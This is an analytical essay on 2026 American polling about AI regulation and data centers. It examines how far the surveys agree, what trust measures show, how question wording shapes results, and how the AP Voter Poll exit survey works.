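Possible rules for data centers include limits on electricity or water use, noise standards, minimum distances from homes, and a requirement that companies pay for the power lines they need. In the AP-NORC poll, most Americans in both parties supported making data centers pay for grid upgrades, requiring them to use clean energy, and limiting how many data centers companies can build. Making a company pay for its grid connection protects other customers from higher bills but lets it build as much as it can afford, while a cap on new facilities stops some projects even if they cost the neighbors nothing.

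Americans agree much less when pollsters list specific policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 adults, who could choose any of seven ideas they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing, but no idea had majority support. The most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend, got 39.9%, and many people would not call a tax regulation. People tend to select fewer ideas from a list than they would approve if asked about each one separately, so the survey probably understates support for each idea. It still shows how a large majority for "more" regulation can consist of several smaller groups who want different things.

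*Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two possible alliances across party lines in Congress. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would curb the big technology companies and slow AI down. In the other, pragmatists from both parties would try to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Daniel Castro, who wrote it, works for a think tank that generally favors the technology industry, and "pragmatic" is his word for the side he prefers. The distinction is still useful because voters for either alliance could say that the government is doing too little, but each group would be disappointed by the other's laws.

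USC also did not publish how strongly people felt about regulation, so the 78% who said "too little" could include many with only a mild preference. The Penn survey did measure strength of opinion on local data centers, and found 44% strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed. Some of USC's respondents may have formed their opinion on the spot. In September, Kennedy (2026) noted in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that many Americans were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, and Climate Power found that one in five voters had heard nothing about them. If that was still roughly true in October, either almost everyone who had heard of data centers said "too little," or some people who had heard nothing about them said it too.

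Opinions of that kind can change quickly when people learn something new. The Rainey Center, a policy group that has polled on data centers three times, told voters that modern facilities recycle their water and can reuse it for up to a decade. Net support, the share in favor minus the share against, rose by 31 points. Voters in this message test heard one favorable claim and no rebuttal, so the effect would probably be smaller outside a survey. Still, someone who objects mainly to water use might stop demanding regulation after hearing the claim.

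Finally, respondents could say there was "too little" regulation without weighing its drawbacks. Rules could raise the cost of AI services, delay construction jobs or, as Johnson argued, help China. The Rainey Center included one possible downside when it asked whether the country should prioritize local concerns about electricity and water, even if companies then build more data centers overseas, or make it easier to build at home. Local concerns led by 48% to 28%, and about a quarter chose neither. The 48% is not directly comparable with USC's 78%, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. But it is probably a better guide to how many people would still back strict rules on data centers after an opponent pointed out the drawbacks.

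## Why do people who distrust the government want it to regulate?

The national government is the obvious body to write and enforce any new data center rules, but Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 59% of Americans in the USC survey do not trust it "at all" to do what is best for society in the development of data centers. For big tech companies, the share is 71%.

The people who distrust the government and the people who want it to do more are such large groups that they must overlap. In the survey, 78% said the government does too little to regulate data centers, and 59% said they have no trust in the national government. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of Americans must hold both views. This means that at least about 63% of those with no trust in the government think it regulates data centers too little.

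### What the trust figures leave out

The 71% leaves out anyone who trusts big tech companies even a little, so the remaining 29% are not necessarily fans of the industry.

This also makes it risky to rank Big Tech and the national government by trust. Suppose 10% of Americans trust Big Tech "a little" and 25% trust the government "a little." Then 81% would have little or no trust in Big Tech and 84% would have little or no trust in the government, making the government the less trusted of the two instead of Big Tech. The 10% and 25% are invented, but the published results don't rule them out.

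The article's text gives no trust percentages by party or AI use. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin write only that most Republicans and most daily AI users do not trust big tech companies, and that both groups are "slightly less negative" than other Americans about Big Tech and the national government. It is interesting that Republicans were only slightly less negative about the national government, since their party held the White House.

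It would also help to know which companies people had in mind. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports an October poll in which Republicans viewed Elon Musk favorably by a net 31 points and Mark Zuckerberg unfavorably by a net 12. A Republican who thinks of Meta when asked about "big tech companies" may give a different answer from one who thinks of Musk's businesses.

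### Is distrust a "key predictor"?

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of Big Tech "one key predictor of wanting regulation," but the 71% figure they cite shows only how common distrust is. Calling it a predictor requires evidence that people who distrust Big Tech are more likely than others to want regulation, and they published no correlation or model.

The published percentages are compatible with almost any relationship, as the table shows for data centers.

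| Possible relationship | "Too little" among people with no trust in Big Tech | "Too little" among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible link | 100% | 24% |
| No link | 78% | 78% |
| Strongest possible link in the opposite direction | 69% | 100% |

All three rows produce the same national results, 71% and 78%. The first row is much more plausible than the last, but the national results don't establish which row is correct.

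A cross-table would show which row is closest to the truth. With about 2,100 respondents in the distrustful group and 860 in the other, a 5-point gap would probably not be due to chance, even with a design effect of 2. The word "key" suggests a larger gap, perhaps comparable to the 19-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

A regression would go further, by comparing people who are alike in other ways. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers often use logistic regression:

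log(p/(1−p)) = a + b₁(no trust in Big Tech) + b₂(Democrat) + b₃(age) + …

Here p is the probability that a person says "too little," and b₁ measures how much distrust raises the odds of that answer among people with the same party, age and so on. It would be fair to call distrust "key" if b₁ stayed large after adding the other variables to the model, and if leaving distrust out made the predictions clearly worse.

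Party probably explains little of the link between distrust of Big Tech and support for regulation, even though Democrats want more regulation and also seem to trust Big Tech less. In a hypothetical sample with equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, 80% of Democrats, 71% of independents and 62% of Republicans have no trust in Big Tech, and distrust makes no difference to anyone's view of regulation. About 77% of distrustful people would then say there is "too little" regulation, compared with 75% of everyone else. If USC's data contain a 20-point gap, party is not the main reason for it.

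Distrust of technology companies might not cause the demand for regulation. A person whose electricity bill has doubled may blame the companies and want stricter rules, without either opinion leading to the other. Weak regulation could also cause the distrust, if people see a company build whatever it likes and conclude that it can't be trusted.

### An experiment on data centers and trust

An experiment can provide better evidence of causes than a cross-table. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes one by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, published on the same day as the USC survey. The researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Respondents rated how they would feel about the facility,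 whom it would benefit, and how "opportunistic" its builder was, meaning willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least. They preferred living near a nuclear plant to living near a data center. They rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four and expected data centers to bring the fewest local benefits. In written comments, one in three people mentioned jobs for the warehouse, always positively. Only 15% mentioned jobs for the data center, and a fifth of those were skeptical.

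Cole attributes the backlash to distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government. The experiment supports part of this. The researchers randomly assigned which facility people considered, so the results are good evidence that data centers provoke more suspicion of their builders than warehouses do. But the researchers did not randomly assign distrust, so the link between distrust and opposition is a correlation. People welcomed landfills less than data centers even though they thought better of landfill builders, so distrust can't fully explain opposition.

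A connection to Big Tech also isn't enough to make a building unpopular. The researchers chose warehouses partly because people associate them with Amazon, and warehouses were the most popular of the four building types. Cole's explanation is that people expect jobs from a warehouse but see data center builders as opportunistic because they bring so little to the town. If so, distrust comes partly from people thinking they are getting a bad deal. The researchers measured local opposition rather than demand for regulation, so none of this tests USC's claim directly.

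The blogger Andy Masley argues, from what he calls limited information, that the backlash is about data centers and the claims people believe about them, rather than Big Tech's power, job losses or AI safety. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports a September poll by Navigator in which the most common worries about data centers were energy use and higher utility bills (44%) and water scarcity (38%). Only 24% chose secrecy and residents' lack of say, the worry closest to distrust.

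However, the two views are hard to separate. Companies often promise to pay for their own power, and people who believe them have less reason to worry about their electricity bills.

### What Gallup measured

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin also write that the national government was "the least trusted of 25 rated sectors" in Gallup's 2025 industry ratings. The government did rank last, but Gallup did not ask about trust. Gallup's *Five Questions About Views of Business and Industry Sectors* explains that people give their general opinion of each sector on a five-point scale from "very positive" to "very negative." A person may view the government negatively because of high taxes or slow service and still trust it to inspect a power line.

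In August 2025, 23% of Americans viewed the federal government positively and 28% viewed the pharmaceutical industry positively, according to EMARKETER. Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* also reports that 59% viewed the computer industry positively, the second-highest rating of the 25 sectors rated, which Agsten and Bruine de Bruin did not mention. If these ratings measured trust, they would show that Americans trust computer companies far more than the government, the opposite of what USC found.

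The two results don't really conflict, because people can like a company's products and still not trust it with the local water supply. "The computer industry" may bring laptops to mind, while USC asked about big tech companies and the controversial data centers they build.

The Bentley-Gallup survey would have been a better comparison because it asks Americans how much they trust various groups to act in society's best interest, which is very close to USC's wording. Bentley University's *Americans trust business more than federal government* reports that 31% trusted the federal government in 2025 and 43% trusted businesses. In the 2026 survey of 3,270 adults, conducted in May, 41% trusted businesses. The share who did not trust the federal government rose from 69% to 74%, according to Bentley University. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin are right that few Americans trust the national government,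 but the Bentley-Gallup results show that more trust business.

### Is the government just the lesser evil?

One simple answer is that people distrust companies even more than they distrust the government. Since 71% of Americans have no trust in Big Tech and 59% have none in the national government, at least 12% must have no trust in Big Tech but some trust in the government.

Whether this explanation holds generally, though, depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that lack of confidence in the government was more common than lack of confidence in companies in both parties, by 8 points among Republicans and 9 among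 Democrats.

Unlike USC, Pew asked about AI rather than data centers and about "U.S. companies" rather than Big Tech, and it combined the two lowest answers. Pew also asked whether the government could regulate AI well, while USC asked whether it would act in society's interest. Someone might think that officials mean well but don't understand AI, or that they understand it but act in the industry's interest.

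People can want the government to regulate companies even if they trust it no more than the companies. They only have to think the companies would behave better with a flawed regulator than with none. The main alternative that fall was self-regulation, and few people wanted it. When Navigator Research asked people in October to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21% included AI companies.

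### "Too little" as a complaint

Distrusting the government and wanting it to regulate may conflict less than they seem to, because "the government is doing too little" is itself a criticism of the government. Someone who thinks Washington has sided with the technology companies could give that as the reason for both views.

The group results fit this reading. Republicans and daily AI users are slightly less negative than others about the national government, and they are also less likely to say it does too little. If distrust mainly made people wary of regulation, the more distrustful groups would want less of it. This evidence is only suggestive because the groups differ in many other ways. USC could check it by comparing respondents who have no trust in the government with everyone else.

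Polls by Navigator Research also suggest that people were dissatisfied with how politicians were handling AI. In October, 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 33% approved. A month earlier, only 19% thought Trump and congressional Republicans were focused on AI, and 13% thought congressional Democrats were, as Boudreau reported. "Too little" is a natural answer for people who think neither party is paying attention to AI.

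Still, dissatisfaction with the government's record can't explain all of the demand for regulation. When Navigator asked people whether they wanted more regulation, without asking them to judge that record, two-thirds said yes.

### Who should do the regulating?

People who distrust the federal government might also want their state or county to regulate more strictly. USC's trust result is about the "national government", while respondents who answered "too little" could have been thinking of state or county regulation. Bentley University found that in 2025, 50% of Americans trusted local governments to act in society's best interest, compared with 31% for the federal government.

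This explanation works less well for AI, because few people want the states to lead on regulating it. In the spring round of the Penn survey, only 15% did, and the share was the same among Democrats and Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 33% were not sure who should lead, and that this share was 42% among people who had not used AI in the past month.

Of the possible AI regulators for which Navigator Research reported results, the most popular was independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry, picked by 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration was picked by 33% and an international organization by 21%, while 17% trusted none of the options. Navigator did not ask why, but people who trust neither the government nor the industry would probably want a regulator independent of both.

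These results partly explain why people who distrust the government want it to regulate. In practice, a government would have to choose the experts, pay them and give them power over companies. A person can therefore want Congress to pass a law but want its members to have no say in how the experts apply it. The 33% who picked a new agency went further, because that agency would be part of the national government. Perhaps they think of the Food and Drug Administration as different from "the government," much as people can dislike Congress but trust the weather service.

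However, only 48% picked independent experts, even though respondents could choose up to three options and "independent" and "experts" are both flattering words. The question was also about AI, and people may prefer someone else to decide where a data center goes or who pays for its power lines.

Americans are less sure which politicians to trust on AI. In the same October poll, 32% trusted Democrats more, 23% trusted Trump and Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. That last share was only 20% for immigration and 26% for jobs and the economy, according to Navigator Research.

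Some of the 44% probably don't know where the parties stand on AI, since the total includes "don't know" as well as "neither", and the parties have had less time to make their positions known on AI than on immigration. Others dislike both parties in general. In April, Navigator Research's *Who Do Americans Trust* found that about six in ten independents trusted neither party, or were unsure, on a range of issues. Neither explanation suggests that these people oppose regulation, because a voter can want stricter rules on AI without knowing which party would write them.

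## Do other polls find the same demand for regulation?

Other polls from 2026 also found that most Americans want more regulation of AI. Their majorities were somewhat smaller than USC's, between 65% and 74%, and much of the difference probably comes from the answer choices the polls offered.

### The closest match

Penn's Annenberg Public Policy Center, an academic institute with no obvious stake in the result, asked US citizens almost the same question as USC did. Its survey asked whether the government had done "too little," "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The polling company SSRS interviewed members of a probability panel, mostly online. Between February 17 and March 20, 65% of 1,330 people said "too little." Rozansky reported that 68% of 1,320 people gave that answer between June 16 and July 19.

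The rise from 65% to 68% could be due to chance. Most of the summer respondents had also answered in the spring, and among those 1,241 people, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of ±3.7 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 11 points between Penn's spring figure and USC's 76%. The margin of error on that gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.76 × 0.24/2,980 + 1.68 × 0.654 × 0.346/1,330) ≈ 0.040

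or about 4 points. The first term assumes a design effect of 2 for USC, and the second uses the 1.68 that the Annenberg Public Policy Center published for its spring round. The gap between Penn's summer figure and USC's is 8 points, still twice the margin. To bring even that gap within the margin, USC's design effect would have to be above 20.

### Why is USC's figure higher?

USC asked its question later, in October, and demand for regulation had been growing slowly. Navigator Research found a rise of 6 points in the ten months to October. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 5 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and Penn's rose by 2.5 points between spring and summer. Each rise is roughly half a point a month. At that pace, the seven months between Penn's spring round and the USC survey would add about 4 points, leaving about 7 points of the difference between the two polls unexplained.

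Opinion may have moved faster in the fall, after the cyberattack on Hugging Face and the warnings from inside the AI industry. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 21% in October. But people can make AI a higher priority without changing their views on regulating it, and Penn has published no fall figure that would show whether those views changed.

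The answer options are the most likely cause of the remaining gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, as Penn was finishing its spring round. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, "or not," and 74% said it was not. That is 9 points above Penn's figure for the same month, so timing can't explain the gap.

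Penn's respondents could say "about the right amount," and 26% did. Quinnipiac's had to choose between saying the government was doing enough, which only 13% did, and saying it wasn't. Someone who feels that things are more or less fine has an obvious answer in Penn's survey but not in Quinnipiac's. The interview method could also matter, since Quinnipiac's respondents spoke to a person and most of Penn's did not.

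If USC offered no easy middle answer, demand for regulation would have grown little between Quinnipiac's 74% in March and USC's 76% in October.

A "not sure" option could have a similar effect, depending on how USC counted it. Only 1% of Penn's respondents were unsure, and Penn kept them in the total, so they hardly affect its figure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 13% gave no opinion. If USC left out a similar share of its respondents, counting them would lower its figure to roughly Penn's summer result.

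Differences between the two panels probably matter less. USC's figures are higher than Penn's summer figures within each party, by 6 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, so having too many Democrats in USC's sample can't explain the gap. Penn interviewed only citizens, while USC's panel is also open to other residents. But non-citizens are roughly 8% of adults, so including them would have raised Penn's 68% by less than 3 points even if all of them had said "too little." The two panels may also attract different kinds of people, which is harder to rule out.

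The later date could account for around 4 of the 11 points, and the answer options for most of the rest. Until USC publishes its questionnaire, the two surveys are not enough to show that demand for regulation rose from 65% to 76% in seven months.

### Age, AI use and independents

The Penn survey also helps explain why USC found younger adults slightly less likely than older ones to say "too little," although other polls find the young more hostile to AI. Penn's summer figures are 74% for people under 30, 64% for those aged 30 to 49, 67% for those aged 50 to 64 and 70% for those 65 or older. Combining the highest group with the lowest, as USC roughly did with Gen Z and Millennials, gives about 68% for everyone under 50, almost the same as for those 50 or older.

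Frequent AI users' support for regulation was only slightly below the national figure in three surveys, by 3 points in the USC survey, 4 in Navigator's October poll and 5 in Penn's summer round. Penn's results do not clearly show the drop between infrequent users and non-users that USC found. In the summer, 70% of light users and 71% of non-users said "too little." This makes it more likely that USC's drop was due to chance, though Penn's light users include people who use AI a few times a month, and USC's highest figure came from people who use it less than monthly.

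The share of Penn's independents who said "too little" was 61% in both spring and summer. The original spring report put it at 72%, but the center then changed how it sorted people into parties, which increased the number of independents in the spring sample from 115 to 162 and lowered the spring figure to 61%.

### Polls from October

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that advises politicians and campaigners on messages, asked about regulation in early October, close to the time of the USC survey. It found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. More regulation was favored by 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans. The total may be lower than USC's because Navigator asked what people want, while USC asked about the government's record, and people can agree that the government has done too little but still doubt that more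 rules would help.

The table compares the polls that asked about regulation. The last column is the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Choices | Want more | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, spring | Feb. 17–Mar. 20, 1,330 citizens | Too little, too much, about right | 65% | 24 points |
| Quinnipiac University | Mar. 19–23, 1,397 adults | Doing enough, or not | 74% | 29 points |
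| Penn, summer | June 16–July 19, 1,320 citizens | Too little, too much, about right | 68% | 22 points |
| Navigator Research | Early October | More or less regulation | 66% | 13 points |
| USC | October, 2,980 adults | "Too little"; others unpublished | 76% | 18 points |

Two other October polls measured attitudes that could lead people to want regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast." Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already held this view in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure. The questions were worded differently, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful, but there is no sign of a surge in this opinion.

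Worry about the pace of AI is also less partisan than the demand for regulation. In a late-May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. That 5-point gap is smaller than any in the table. Republicans may be nearly as uneasy about AI as Democrats but have more doubts about asking the government to act.

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll complicates that reading because it found a 16-point gap on a broader question. Ipsos interviewed members of its KnowledgePanel, also a probability panel. Overall, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, ABC News reported. Asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% called it good and 49% called it bad.

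Those figures show that disliking AI and wanting to regulate it are separate opinions. If 42% of Americans think AI is good for society and 76% think the government regulates it too little, at least 18% must think both. The 18% is approximate because it combines two surveys, but it would take a large error in one of them to eliminate the overlap.

### How opinion on data centers moved during 2026

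Opposition to data centers grew much faster than demand for AI regulation. In the Penn survey, the share opposed to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Opposition also rose by 12.5 points among people who answered both times, so the increase wasn't caused by surveying different people. All of the growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share "somewhat" opposed fell from 18% to 16%.

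Penn's respondents therefore turned sharply against data centers in their area without becoming much more likely to say that the government regulates AI too little. There is no earlier figure to compare with USC's 78% on regulating data centers, so it is unclear whether that share rose with local opposition or was already high.

Pew asked about the effects of data centers in January and again between July 20 and August 9, when it surveyed 10,548 adults. Kennedy reports these shares calling data centers "mostly bad":

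| Effect on | January | August | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Energy costs at home | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Tax revenue for the area | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

The negative share grew most, by 19 points, for quality of life nearby. Even on jobs and tax revenue, the industry's main selling points, it grew by 9 points, though it remained small.

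Many people still had no definite view. In August, only 4% said data centers were mostly good for the environment, and the same share said this about home energy costs and nearby quality of life. Subtracting the good and bad answers leaves 42% on the environment, 46% on energy costs and 47% on quality of life. These people saw no clear effect either way, were unsure, had not heard of data centers or skipped the question. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) similarly reported that few Americans claimed to know a lot about data centers.

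Many people are undecided, so the measured level of opposition depends on whether a poll lets them say so. In March, Penn offered "neither" as an answer, and 30% chose it while 49% were opposed. Quinnipiac offered no such choice that month, and 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, with 24% in favor. The word "AI" in Quinnipiac's question may also have increased opposition. In May, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten were opposed, including 48% strongly.

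POLITICO's poll gives the longest series, though it shows lower levels of opposition. In January, 28% opposed a data center within three miles of their home, and by October half did, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). CNBC asked in October about an AI data center within ten miles and found 63% against and 13% in favor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). People should mind a data center less when it is farther away, so other differences between the polls must explain CNBC's higher figure.

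In a July survey by Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy that works with technology companies, 38% said they would support a data center near their home and 34% said they would oppose one. Yet Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) reported that nearly half of the same respondents supported a temporary ban on construction and only 16% opposed it. The 34% is far below the opposition found in other summer polls, so it deserves little weight alone. But the two results together suggest that some people would accept a data center nearby and still want construction to stop for a while, perhaps so that governments can write rules first.

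ABC News reports that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers anywhere in the US, and opposition was somewhat higher to building them in people's own communities. If people were only protecting their own neighborhoods, national opposition would be much lower than local opposition.

### Were the parties converging or dividing?

Both parties turned against data centers during 2026. Whether they did so at the same speed depends on the poll.

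POLITICO's July poll found that opposition to data centers had grown in both parties since January, but much faster among Democrats (Long and Blaeser, 2026, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*). In the Penn survey, the gap between the parties instead narrowed from 18 points to 15, as local opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The margin of error for a change in a gap between groups of this size is about 10 points, so the Penn figures are compatible with some widening, though not with a dramatic one.

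The two polls also cover different periods. POLITICO's comparison starts in January, a month or more before Penn's first interviews. The polls could both be right if Democrats moved early and Republicans later.

By October, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to support a nearby data center. CNBC found that 4% of Democrats supported one and 80% were opposed, while 24% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters were supportive. Among people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, 29% were supportive and 40% were opposed, even though Trump had spent months promoting data centers.

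Trump's support for data centers may itself have pushed Democrats away, since many voters follow their party once they learn its position. In February, *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) described a POLITICO poll in which opinions swung when the projects were associated with Trump. More people have made that association since. According to POLITICO, the share of Americans who saw Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers rose from 38% in January to nearly half in October.

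The evidence on regulation is thinner and also mixed. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported Navigator's December 2025 poll, in which 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. By October, support had risen 11 points among Democrats and only 2 among Republicans, widening the gap from 4 points to 13. In the Penn survey, the gap narrowed from 24 points to 22 between the spring and the summer. USC's 18-point gap lies between the latest Navigator and Penn figures. USC found majorities for regulation in both parties in October, but without an earlier round, its survey can't show whether the parties were getting closer.

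The safest conclusion is that the parties moved in the same direction, though the gap between them probably widened somewhat, mainly because Democrats had become so hostile to data centers. Republicans did not become more favorable to data centers or less interested in regulation in any of these polls.

### Polls that attach conditions

Several organizations tested whether better rules would make people more willing to accept data centers, which a question about "too little" regulation doesn't measure. Most had a reason to hope that rules would help.

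The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that describes its research as independent but favors stronger AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11. Asked about a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules, 57% said to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38% and support rose to 47%, according to the institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026).

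A 19-point drop is far too large to be chance with a sample of that size. It is surprising because the guardrails concerned AI, and a rule about AI safety doesn't lower the neighbors' electricity bills or reduce the noise. One explanation comes from the University of Virginia researchers who compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) argues that people asked about a data center are judging the whole AI industry. If so, a promise to control the industry could make a data center more acceptable.

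Another possible explanation is that "guardrails" is an appealing word. Few people would prefer an unsafe version of anything. The survey asked respondents to choose between a data center with AI guardrails and one built under no rules, and 74% chose the guardrails while 6% chose no rules.

The institute also oversold the result. It describes "majority support" for the data center with guardrails, but only 47% of voters would accept it. It then says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would, which can't be right if the overall figure is 47%. Those percentages fit the question in which both options were data centers, where voters could choose the safer one without accepting either.

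The same poll asked about a specific rule, a "formal review process" for AI models before wide release. The Star-Telegram reported that 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported it. These shares are close to those answering "too little" in Penn's poll that summer, which suggests that at least one specific rule can attract nearly as many people as the general complaint. Days before the poll, Trump had asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for government review.

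Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,202 registered voters from July 17 to 19. ARI (2026) reports that 57% preferred clear rules for data centers, 23% preferred a moratorium on all new ones, 9% wanted neither and 12% were unsure. The wording favored the rules option, which allowed only "responsible" data centers and listed transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher electric bills. The moratorium option listed no benefits.

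Even so, ARI's result is a useful check on polls that ask only about a moratorium. Nearly half of Milltown's respondents supported a temporary ban that same month, about twice the 23% in ARI's poll who chose a ban on all new projects. Part of the difference is that ARI's ban sounds harsher than a temporary one. But some people probably support a moratorium because they want rules, and they choose rules when a pollster offers them.

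Third Way, a think tank that opposes a national moratorium, makes a similar case in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices*, based on a March survey of 1,000 registered voters. In the survey, 70% worried about data centers raising their utility bills, and 48% thought a temporary moratorium would lower electricity prices. But making technology companies cover their own costs had much broader support than a ban.

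In October, Semafor reported the same pattern in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Support for statewide moratoriums in that poll softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. This finding is convenient for the companies, because a commitment is easier for them to accept than a law, but it doesn't show that voters would believe the commitment. In ARI's survey, 80% agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities when they negotiate about data centers.

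These polls show that many people who want more regulation would accept data centers under rules they liked, so the 78% who answered "too little" in USC's survey do not all want construction to stop. But 38% still opposed the data center with guardrails attached in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, and opinion soured further over the next several months.

Money seems less likely than rules to persuade people to accept data centers. In October, Heatmap Pro, the data service of an energy and climate news outlet, asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept in exchange for a data center near them. More than half said no amount would be enough, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000. A developer offered the same amount to residents of Hazle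 Township, Pennsylvania, who compared it to a bribe.

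## How do the findings compare with the exit polls?

The polls described so far covered adults or registered voters, some of whom did not vote on November 3, while an exit poll covers only people who voted. The 2026 exit poll supports part of what USC found. In it, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. By coincidence, USC found that the same percentage of people think the government does too little to regulate AI.

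### One poll under several names

NBC News, CBS News and the Associated Press (AP) each published results on data centers under its own name. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts these as three surveys and reports opposition of 76% for both NBC and CBS and about three-quarters for AP.

The exit poll results all come from one survey, the Voter Poll, which SSRS ran for AP, ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News, MS NOW and NBC News, according to WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an explainer that AP wrote. SSRS also did the interviews for the Penn survey. Each partner puts its own name on the results, but the networks prepare the questionnaire together, according to the methods statement for the previous year's poll (SSRS, 2025). The matching figures from NBC and CBS and AP's "about three-quarters" are therefore a single finding.

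A quick calculation fits this. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows that 34% of voters called themselves Democrats, 33% Republicans and 33% independents or something else. CBS reported that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. Combining ABC's shares with CBS's results gives

0.34 × 87 + 0.33 × 78 + 0.33 × 62 ≈ 75.8

which rounds to the 76% that both NBC and CBS published.

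Lundry's mistake is understandable, because there used to be two separate surveys. Edison Research alone ran the exit polls for the television networks' pool from 2003, and AP ran its own survey, VoteCast, in general elections from 2018 to 2024. If both had found 76%, each would have been a check on the other. SSRS has since bought Edison, and SSRS (2026) describes the Voter Poll as a merger of the two methods. News organizations save money by sharing one survey and no longer have to explain why their exit polls disagree, but an error in the Voter Poll now appears in all of their coverage.

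### How SSRS reached voters

Interviewers standing outside polling places would miss everyone who voted early or by mail, so most of the Voter Poll took place by other means. SSRS surveyed people in all 50 states from October 22 to November 3, aiming for about 75,000 interviews. They came from three sources:

- SSRS drew a random sample of registered voters from state voter files and invited them by mail, text, email or phone.
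- It added members of its own probability panel whom it could find in the voter file.
- The polling company Verasight supplied members of its panel, some of whom it had recruited through internet advertising rather than at random. Verasight checked that they were registered to vote.

Many of these people had already voted when they answered. According to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026), SSRS contacted the others again, starting at 5 p.m. the day before the election, to ask whether they had voted, how, and for whom. In the 2025 poll, SSRS kept the original answers of people it couldn't reach again and estimated each person's probability of voting.

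The traditional exit poll was the smaller part. On November 3, interviewers went to randomly selected precincts in 15 states, including Georgia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, and approached voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth person to leave. Those who agreed filled out a short questionnaire and put it in a box. SSRS aimed for about 25,000 of these interviews.

The two targets add up to 100,000, but the national results come from fewer people. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters, and ABC's table lists about 79,700 respondents for most questions. The difference is probably partly due to people who answered before the election and then didn't vote.

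With a sample of 80,000, chance has very little effect on the results. ABC's table shows that only about half the respondents answered some of the questions, so the data center question may have gone to about 39,500 people. The design effect could also be large, because SSRS interviewed extra people in small states to produce results for each one. For example, Alaska has about 0.2% of the US population but supplied 1.4% of Verasight's interviews. Even with half the sample and a design effect of 4, the margin of error on the 76% would be only ±0.8 points.

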